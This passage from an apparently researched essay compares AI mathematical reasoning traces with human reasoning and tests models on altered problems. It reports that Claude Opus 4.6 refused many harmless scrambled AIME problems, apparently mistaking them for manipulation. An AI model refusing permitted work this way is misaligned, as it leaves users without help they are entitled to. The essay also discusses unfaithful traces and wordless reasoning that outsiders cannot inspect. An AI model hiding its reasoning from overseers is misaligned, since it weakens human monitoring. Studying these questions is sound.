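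The middle column shows almost no benefit from written reasoning on MATH-500 only because Qwen4-Max still reasoned in writing, giving long answers to 79% of the problems when asked for the answer alone. The last column is a better guide to what the model can do without writing, though starting its reply and cutting it short can disturb its answers in other ways. In that column, removing the written steps lowered the score on competition problems by only 16 points, so when the model writes a correct trace for a problem like these, it often could have reached the answer without it.

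The 29 open-weight models also wrote more on harder problems, much as people are more likely to use paper for them. Ariel and colleagues rated each problem's difficulty by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. For every 10-point increase in difficulty, the odds that a model would write a long answer, despite being asked for the answer alone, rose by 11%.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* puts difficulty on a scale of human time. It estimates the length of problem that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. The usual method is to fit a curve such as

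P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵏ)

where *t* is how long a person would need, *k* sets how steeply success falls, and *H* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the probability is exactly one half. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, *H* was 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. If that continued for another year, the best models would reach almost nine minutes. The human times are a weak point, because Greenblatt had a language model estimate them instead of timing people.

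Nine minutes is enough for many school competition problems but far less than the average of an hour and a half that contestants have for each problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These measurements are also getting harder to repeat. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

### What people leave unsaid

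People also do steps in arithmetic that they don't report, such as recalling a memorised sum. Someone who reads that 36 + 59 = 815 will probably notice that the total is too large before checking any column, which is a little like the path Claude uses to estimate a sum's rough size. A think-aloud protocol would not explain how a person multiplied 6 by 7, so it would be unfair to call a model's trace unfaithful for not explaining how the model did it.

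But Claude left out more than the details of single steps. By Ericsson and Simon's account, a person who adds 36 and 59 mentally should be able to report intermediate results, such as the 15 from the ones column, or 96 if they added 60 and then took away 1. Claude's intermediate results were "near 92" and "ends in 5", but it mentioned neither. Instead it reported a 15 and a carried 1, which played no visible part in its computation. This differs from the error Maier's participants made, which was about what had caused an idea.

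Mathematicians and models also differ in how much they can reason without writing. A mathematician can follow a long argument without speaking or writing, and return to it over days. A model can pass unwritten information from one token to later ones, but its fixed number of layers keeps any chain of unwritten steps short. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for companies to report this limit for each new model design, because some designs would let models do far more reasoning without writing.

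On a long problem, a current model's raw trace may contain more of its reasoning than a think-aloud protocol contains of a mathematician's. Poincaré could work towards his discovery for weeks without leaving a record of it. A language model that uses millions of tokens on a proof has to include at least some of its intermediate results in those tokens, although a reader may not recognise them and a published summary may omit them.

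## Strong mathematical results from reasoning that does not look human

A reasoning trace can contain everything a model needs to reach an answer and still be hard for a person to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, is a well-documented early case. Later systems have proved hard theorems using sentence fragments, searches without prose, or millions of lines of code.

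### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its readable successor

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it skipped the usual first stage, in which a model copies worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 77.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, rose from about 55% to about 90%. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each AIME problem, the score reached 86.7%, far above the average human contestant's. But the reasoning traces were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese.

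R1-Zero still depended heavily on human writing. It was built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from web pages and e-books that included a great deal of mathematics and some answers by OpenAI's models. During reinforcement learning, ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can become strong without copying a set of tidy reasoning traces, but not that it can do so without human mathematics.

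The mixture of languages might have helped the model, for example if some ideas are easier to express in Chinese. DeepSeek tested this on a much smaller model by adding a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A trace with 850 English words and 150 Chinese words, on a question in English, would earn a reward of 0.85. Without this reward, the small model's traces mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language consistent, with about the same mathematics score and a slightly lower coding score. The mixing seems to have contributed little to the mathematics. DeepSeek thinks it may have come from the base model's training text, which was mostly Chinese and English. R1-Zero is about a hundred times larger than the model in this test, so keeping its language consistent could affect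 its scores differently.

DeepSeek deliberately made the released model, DeepSeek-R1, read more naturally. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company collected R1-Zero's traces and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained R1 on the rewritten traces before starting reinforcement learning. As a result, R1 often writes "I", whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek describes its motive as mainly "product-driven", since users find such text more engaging, and admits that the style may lead them to trust the model too much.

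The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese olympiad for high-school students, and MATH-500 is a selection of problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 95.9 |
| After copying the rewritten traces | 59.0 | 58.0 | 94.2 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 95.9 |
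| After copying a much larger set of examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 95.4 |
| Released R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 97.3 |

The model in the second row had been trained to copy only a few thousand traces and had not yet had any reinforcement learning of its own, so the fall does not show how much readability hurts performance. DeepSeek attributes the fall to the small number of examples. The released R1 did slightly better than R1-Zero on two of the tests but about nine points worse on the Chinese olympiad. Too much else changed between the two models to attribute this gap to style.

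DeepSeek preferred examples that start with understanding the problem, followed by reflection and verification, which may partly explain why researchers later found a similar order in R1's traces. DeepSeek warns that the "vivid reasoning patterns" mostly reflect its own engineering and do not indicate human-like intelligence.

### Clipped prose and ordinary logic

OpenAI's proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad are finished solutions, but they read like notes. In the third problem, the model had to show that no odd prime *r* can divide a whole number *f*(*n*). It had already shown that *f*(*n*) divides *r*ⁿ − 1 in the case it was considering. If *r* divided *f*(*n*), it would also divide *r*ⁿ − 1. But *r* divides *r*ⁿ, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. The model ended this argument with "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." It also remarked that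 *r* divides *n*, which the argument doesn't need.

Epoch AI calls this style "oddly telegraphic" and more like a raw chain of thought than a final answer, but considers the logic completely human-like. The proof uses much the same approach as a reference solution by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

The first problem shows the opposite combination. In it, *n* straight lines must cover a triangular array of dots with *n* dots along each side, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be parallel to none of the triangle's sides. If *n* is 4, the perimeter has 9 dots. A line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them, so four such lines would cover at most 8. At least one line must therefore run along a side. Removing that line and its dots leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. The argument also works for every larger *n*, so only *n* = 3 needs further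 analysis.

A person can see the smaller triangle at once, and Chen's solution explains the reduction in one sentence. Google's model used paragraphs of algebra for the same step, and OpenAI's proof was logically similar. Epoch AI suggests that the models lack the spatial intuition that makes the shorter argument obvious. Google's solution was written in conventional prose, so its wording alone would not have revealed the less human part.

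*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* collects readers' reactions to the difference in wording between Google's and OpenAI's solutions, which each scored 35 points in total. The Olympiad's president said the graders found Google's solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. Colin Fraser compared the two companies' solutions to one problem and found OpenAI's impenetrable. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, had apologised in advance for the model's "distinct style".

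Ernest Davis, who once came sixth in the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared the proofs that earned OpenAI's model a gold-medal score to an informal talk by an inexperienced speaker who keeps muttering reassurances. He added that every earlier language model had written smooth, elegant proofs, whether right or wrong. If he is right, a polished style was already a poor guide to correctness in those earlier models.

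### AlphaProof's search

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system behind most of the silver-medal score in 2024, works entirely in Lean, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It does not think aloud in any ordinary sense. At each point, Lean lists what the proof has established and what it still has to show. AlphaProof's neural network suggests several next steps, called tactics, and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and concentrates on the branches that look most promising, much as a chess program does with moves.

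During training, each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so AlphaProof learns to favor short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. If one part needs three more tactics and the other needs five, the score from there is −5, not −8. This rewards AlphaProof for dividing a problem into parts of similar difficulty, which is a sensible habit for a person too.

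Single steps can also be familiar. Hubert and colleagues give the example of a tactic that defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. Many textbooks use this step to prove that there are infinitely many primes. No number from 2 to *n* divides *n*! + 1, so *p* must be larger than *n*. A mathematician would recognise the idea, even though the search around it has no counterpart in a think-aloud protocol.

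On hard problems, AlphaProof continues to learn while searching for a proof. A language model generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trains on these. If the task were to prove that *n*² + 45 is a square only for *n* = 2, 6 and 22, one variant might replace 45 with 21, and another might require only a proof that no *n* above 22 works. Pólya similarly advised students to try related problems. But a student can usually explain what they learned from the easier problem, whereas AlphaProof's training changes the network's parameters and leaves no such explanation.

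This method uses a lot of computing. On past Olympiad problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 44% with 12 hours. Training on variants of each problem raised this to 58%, but used an average of 500 chip-days per problem. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which only five human contestants managed.

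AlphaProof's ability was uneven, however. Even after training on variants, it solved about 76% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory but only 20% of those in combinatorics. In 2024 it solved the hardest problem but failed on both combinatorics problems, although they were easier.

### Seventeen million lines

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks even less like human mathematics. Maier points out that Alpöge released it as code, without a paper. It fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the files contain the whole claim. One states the results, and the other derives them from theorems in the remaining 175,185 files.

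Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original but proves the same statements.

The reduction shows that the size of a formal proof reveals little about the reasoning behind it. A checker verifies only that each step follows from earlier ones, so the proof need not record the order in which anyone thought of the steps, or the ideas that failed. For example, *n*² + 45 is a square for exactly three positive integers *n*. If *n*² + 45 = *m*², then *m* is at least *n* + 1, so 45 is at least 2*n* + 1 and *n* is at most 22. A formal proof can simply test all 22 values. Its author may have found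 the solutions by factorising, but the proof would be valid without showing this.

Formal proofs of known theorems also differ from discoveries because the main ideas already exist. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude spent 11 days turning a known argument into 13 million lines of Lean. They proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. Counting only the theorems in the final proof therefore leaves out about 800 that turned out to be unnecessary, as well as any failed attempts.

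A system looking for something new can produce far more text during its search than appears in the final proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once for some 88 hours on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and produced around 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 740 years to read them all. Think-aloud protocols record one person working on one problem, so it is hard to know what human record would be a fair comparison. A large research community might be closer than a single mathematician.

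Checking a proof and understanding it are now separate jobs. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed within a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the code proves the right statement and that several independent programs accept the proof. They also looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright. These gaps are only in the explanation, and the Lean proof is complete. Thurston described a similar situation after the computer proof of the four-colour theorem.

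### Reasoning without words

All of these systems write words or code at some point. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried having a model reason without words. Normally, only the chosen token goes back into a language model as input. Their method, Coconut, instead feeds back the vector (a long list of numbers) from the model's last layer, and repeats this for several rounds before the model writes an answer.

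Choosing a token discards information. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a word that begins a factorisation and 0.4 to one that begins a test of small values, the text follows only one approach once the software picks a word. A vector can in principle carry some information about both into the next round, and the researchers found signs that their model retained several possible next steps this way.

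Coconut used a small model. It did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required a lot of search. On school mathematics, it did worse than written reasoning but better than answering immediately. It demonstrated a different kind of process but did not produce a model that was strong at mathematics.

In 2026, Brauer and colleagues found hidden arithmetic in ordinary large models. This also counts as reasoning without words, though only on short tasks. A model built to reuse its vectors could carry out longer hidden chains of steps, and an outsider would learn much less from its traces about how it reached its answers.

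### Have traces become less human?

After surveying o3-mini-high's traces, Epoch AI predicted in *Beyond benchmark scores* that future reasoning models would resemble human mathematicians less, because developers can generate so much mathematical training data by computer. It contrasted o3-mini-high with AlphaProof, which it believed had learned largely, if not entirely, from such data.

AlphaProof learned from human work as well as from generated data, which can lead a system to reason very differently from people. Hubert and colleagues trained it first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Its 80 million formal practice problems came from about a million problems written in ordinary language.

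The prediction has some support. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's traces were shorter, denser and less branching than those of the other frontier models they studied, but contained broadly similar kinds of step. The study compared recent models with each other, so it does not establish a trend since 2025. Nobody has asked mathematicians to rate newer traces on the scale Epoch AI used.

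According to Ericsson and Simon, experts leave out the steps they have practised most, so a shorter trace that skips routine algebra may be closer to an expert's think-aloud protocol than one that spells everything out. So far, the evidence fits Epoch AI's prediction better for the wording of traces than for the kinds of steps models take.

A trace can look strange for several reasons, which have different implications. One is that training that rewards only correct answers lets the wording drift, because the reward doesn't depend on wording. The best evidence for this is the test of DeepSeek's language reward, in which researchers changed one part of the reward and the model stopped mixing languages. This drift affects how readable a trace is, and in that test it had little to do with mathematical ability.

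Pressure to be brief would leave different signs, such as missing articles and skipped calculations. This pressure can also change the reasoning itself. Some of the trace-shortening methods that Li, Fan and colleagues examined cut verification more than other kinds of work. If pressure to be brief is the cause, the same model should write more normally when it is not under that pressure. The two short editions of the Riemann proof show how much length readability can add, since the readable one is about four times as long as the compact one.

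Deliberate training for readability made R1 sound more like a person than R1-Zero, although the two models performed about equally well on the AIME. If a future model's traces become more natural, its developer may have decided that users prefer them that way.

Epoch AI's explanation is generated data, which should lead to unfamiliar methods as well as unfamiliar wording. The algebra in the 2025 Olympiad proofs is weak evidence of such a change, because earlier models had also used algebra where people would use a picture. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed heavy reinforcement learning for OpenAI's clipped style, while Epoch AI said that it did not know the reason for that style. To find out, researchers would need to compare the wording and steps of traces from versions of the same model that differ only in whether training penalised length.

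## Whether human-like traces predict success on altered problems

When a pupil writes a sound solution, a teacher expects the pupil to solve similar problems too. Exams depend on this expectation, since they use a few questions to assess a whole course. To test whether a model that writes an equally sound solution can also solve similar problems, researchers have altered problems that models can already solve.

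Studies that test AI models on altered problems often make untested assumptions about how humans would perform. *MathConstruct* (2025) gave a Gemini reasoning model 24 variations of each of ten problems. The model solved nearly all of the trivially small variations but struggled with the larger ones. The paper assumes that a contestant who had found the general solution would solve every variation, but it did not test any contestants.

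### A small change that defeats the method

The standard solution to the earlier problem about *n*² + 45 factorises a difference of squares and gives three values of *n*. For *n*² + 77, the same method gives two values, 2 and 38.

Putting a 2 in front of *n*² changes the equation to 2*n*² + 45 = *m*². The standard method fails because *m*² − 2*n*² does not factorise over the whole numbers, but the problem can be solved using remainders after division by 5. A square leaves 0, 1 or 4, so 2*n*² leaves 0, 2 or 3. Since 45 is a multiple of 5, *m*² and 2*n*² must leave the same remainder, which can only be 0. Then *m* and *n* are both multiples of 5, so *m*² − 2*n*² is a multiple of 25. But *m*² − 2*n*² equals 45, which is not a multiple of 25, so the equation has no solutions and the answer is 0.

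A solver who factorises out of habit will answer 3. One who sees that the old method fails but doesn't think of remainders will probably give a different answer or none. Both fail, but only the first misapplies a familiar method, so the specific wrong answer matters as much as the score.

### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with two extra conditions and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but isn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

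| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but the reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Its working was orderly and its arithmetic correct, so the trace looks like that of a careful pupil who misread the question.

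Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The first two columns support this only weakly. GPT-4o's score barely fell when the names and numbers changed, and the researchers concede that the differences they found from the original scores are not significant under a statistical test that critics prefer. The irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more. In *GSM-Plus* (2024), which included a human baseline, models similarly coped with new numbers, but distracting information lowered every model's score more than it lowered people's.

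Newer models can mostly handle the simplest changes to problems. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, fell by only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned in writing.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing the word order or writing the problem back and forth across a grid. They told the models how to undo each change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open-weight model.

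Averages can hide failures on particular problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report that rewording one triangle problem cut GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. They chose this case to show that such failures exist, so it doesn't indicate how common they are.

### New settings and new methods

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection in two ways. Both changes to the text were small, but the original method still worked after the simple change and failed after the hard one.

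| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to pick three people, 10 give consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter is in the middle in only a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three had to sit together, but treated that as the only condition and answered 1/12.

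The hard versions also need more mathematics, so lower scores alone do not show that models were applying old methods blindly. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. These rough estimates suggest that memorisation explains a substantial minority of the failures and ordinary difficulty many of the others.

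Some changes go beyond a new number but don't require a new method. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, produced variants of all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Some variants only rename the variables, at the extreme with strings such as "qzxwvtnp". Others change the setting and the answer but keep the plan of the proof. For example, one problem asks for the best shape for a buoy made partly of two cones. Its variant uses a single cone, but the solver still has to eliminate a variable, differentiate and check the endpoints.

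Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.4% on the original problems, 72.9% with meaningless names and 63.5% in new settings. On a subset of 100 problems, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about 12 points with meaningless names and 24 in new settings. Hao and colleagues see carrying a plan into a new setting as the main remaining weakness of strong models.

The paper's own difficulty check weakens this conclusion. Another language model judged 537 of the rewritten problems to be as hard as the originals. On these, the 18 models in the main study lost only 3.4 points on average, compared with up to 2.0 for renaming. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from rewrites that made the problems harder.

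A better way to detect a misapplied method is to predict, before the test, the wrong answer it would produce. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) did this with scientific calculations. The researchers changed one condition so that the usual formula no longer applied, then calculated the answer that formula would give. Several models returned exactly those numbers. Turning reasoning on made every model less prone to such errors but did not eliminate them. The tasks were not mathematics problems, but the answer 3 in the example with 2*n*² + 45 would be the same kind of evidence.

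Young children can learn to recognise when a usual strategy won't work. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that children aged three to seven gradually learned to distinguish trick riddles from ordinary questions. In one riddle, a driver with the headlights off sees a cow on an unlit road with no moon. The answer is that it is daytime. Adults can also be led by habit, and most of Schoenfeld's students stuck to their first approach whatever happened.

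### The Illusion of Thinking

Researchers can also make a problem larger without changing its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason at length. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both fell to zero accuracy on large ones. Giving the models the algorithm did not prevent this.

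*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is a widely read reply that one of its authors says was written mostly by the model Claude Opus. It argues that the experiment mistook the difficulty of writing out long answers for a failure to reason. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767. At ten tokens a move, listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens. The reply also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. For instance, six or more pairs cannot cross the river under the rules in a boat that holds three, so a model that fails to solve that puzzle has made no mistake.

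There is another reason to be careful with long lists of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, and a single wrong move counts as failure. Its chance of success with *n* discs is

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake is 88% for 7 discs, 36% for 10 and 2% for 12. The score falls even though the model is equally accurate on every move. A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, but could explain the rule for finding them. The reply therefore recommends accepting other forms of solution, which could include a short program that prints the moves.

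Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as they approached the point of collapse, although they had tokens left, and these objections do not explain that. The narrow finding, that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures in text, therefore still looks sound. Later results have weakened the broader claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the reported collapse with the Olympiad gold medals that soon followed and with the famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in May 2026. Finding a new argument and carrying out thousands of routine moves are different abilities, and performance on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

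### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch most of them. If models misunderstand in other ways, they may pass the same exam without understanding the concepts it tests. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. When they asked models to define concepts and then use them, for example by identifying or producing instances, the models often gave a correct definition but misapplied the concept.

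A model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it, just as it can write a good trace and still fail on a variant of the problem. However, the measure of this gap has weaknesses. Suppose a model correctly defines a prime number and then lists 91 as prime, although 91 = 7 × 13. Many adults would make the same mistake, so the error is not evidence of a misunderstanding that no person would have. To find such a misunderstanding, the test has to give people the same tasks.

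Using a concept also takes other skills. A model that can explain a rhyme scheme may choose a bad rhyme because it processes text as tokens and not sounds. A single wrong example might also be a slip, so repeated attempts are better evidence. The study took its concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, so its results do not show how often the problem occurs in mathematics.

### When a failure shows a missing ability

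In a 2020 article on comparing people with machines, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes performance from competence, much as Millière and Rathkopf later did for language models. He recommends comparing people and machines under similar constraints before concluding that one has an ability the other lacks.

In the test with scrambled AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% of its accuracy on average, mostly because it refused to answer. Its score therefore provides almost no evidence about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. Some open-weight models attempted the problems but could not unscramble the text when a change broke words into separate letters. They could solve many of the same problems in normal text, so they failed because they couldn't decode the questions.

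A failure is better evidence of a missing ability when the model has understood the question, has enough tokens, and keeps making the error that a misapplied method would produce. Even then, the ability may be unreliable rather than absent. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the ordered round-table problem 20 times, it answered correctly ten times, and three of its ten mistakes came from reverting to the original problem. A reader who saw only one trace might have concluded that Claude understood the change or that it missed it, depending on the attempt.

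### Predicting success from a trace

Models' wrong traces can be almost as coherent as their correct ones, and right answers can come with invalid steps, so a reader's impression of one solution may not reliably predict whether the next will be correct. Some researchers have looked for more precise predictors.

Hao and colleagues renamed the variables in problems a model had solved correctly, then compared the wording of its old and new solutions after restoring the original names. For every model and every kind of renaming, the two solutions overlapped less when the second attempt failed. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared each response with 200 correct responses to other versions of the same problem. When wrong responses from one Llama model were paired with right ones, the wrong response was further from the 200 correct responses in 74% to 80% of pairs, compared with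 50% expected by chance. Both methods need the trace from the altered problem, so they can detect a failure after the attempt but cannot predict it from the original solution.

Hao and colleagues also tested whether the opening of a good solution helps a model with a variant it has failed. The opening of an expert's solution helped with renamed problems, where only the letters change, but not reliably with new settings. The opening of the model's own correct solution, with the names changed to match, made no clear difference even on renamed problems. The openings stopped at the first equation, so a longer extract might have helped more.

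The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Štefánik and colleagues organised in 2026, comes closest to testing whether human-like traces predict success on altered problems. Given a model and a problem it has solved, entrants must predict whether it will also solve altered versions. In early trials with one model, a method based on the model's confidence while writing its chain of thought was right 69% of the time (give or take about ten points). A probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time (give or take about eight points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

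In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) found that robust answers tended to have shorter traces in a small set of labelled examples. The robust answer had the shorter trace in about 71% of pairs, but the margin of error runs from 45% to 94%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. They also trained a probe to predict trace length from the model's activations before it began writing, and used the predicted length as a measure of difficulty. This measure classified 28 of 34 examples correctly, compared with 24 for a rule based only on the length of the problem. On a set of problems from MATH, however, the relationship reversed, and answers to easier problems were more fragile.

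Two other findings suggest why traces predict so little. In all 20 pairs where two of the four small models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness seemed to depend more on the problem than on which model had solved it. The labels also depended largely on whether a model detected an added condition that contradicted the rest of the problem. In a separate test with such contradictions, the model Skywork detected none in 274 attempts, and in 44% of attempts it gave the answer to the original problem. The original problem contains no contradiction, so even a perfect trace on it cannot show whether the model would detect one.

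Testing variants directly avoids this difficulty. If a model solves ten out of ten randomly chosen variants, its true success rate on such variants is probably above 74%, because a model with a 74% rate would manage this only about 5% of the time:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

No comparable calculation exists for a trace that merely looks competent. But the result applies only to the kind of variant tested, and random sampling can miss the difficult variants. When Mondorf and colleagues searched for the names and numbers most likely to cause trouble, they found drops in performance up to five times as large as with random sampling. They tested older models, and their search needs a template for each problem, which nobody has for an open research question.

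None of these studies measured whether a trace resembled human reasoning. To test whether resemblance predicts success, mathematicians could rate traces from problems a model has solved, as Epoch AI's readers did, and researchers could then test the model on variants of those problems. The templates that Štefánik and colleagues have been building for olympiad-level problems could supply the variants. The ratings would have to improve on predictions based on problem difficulty alone.
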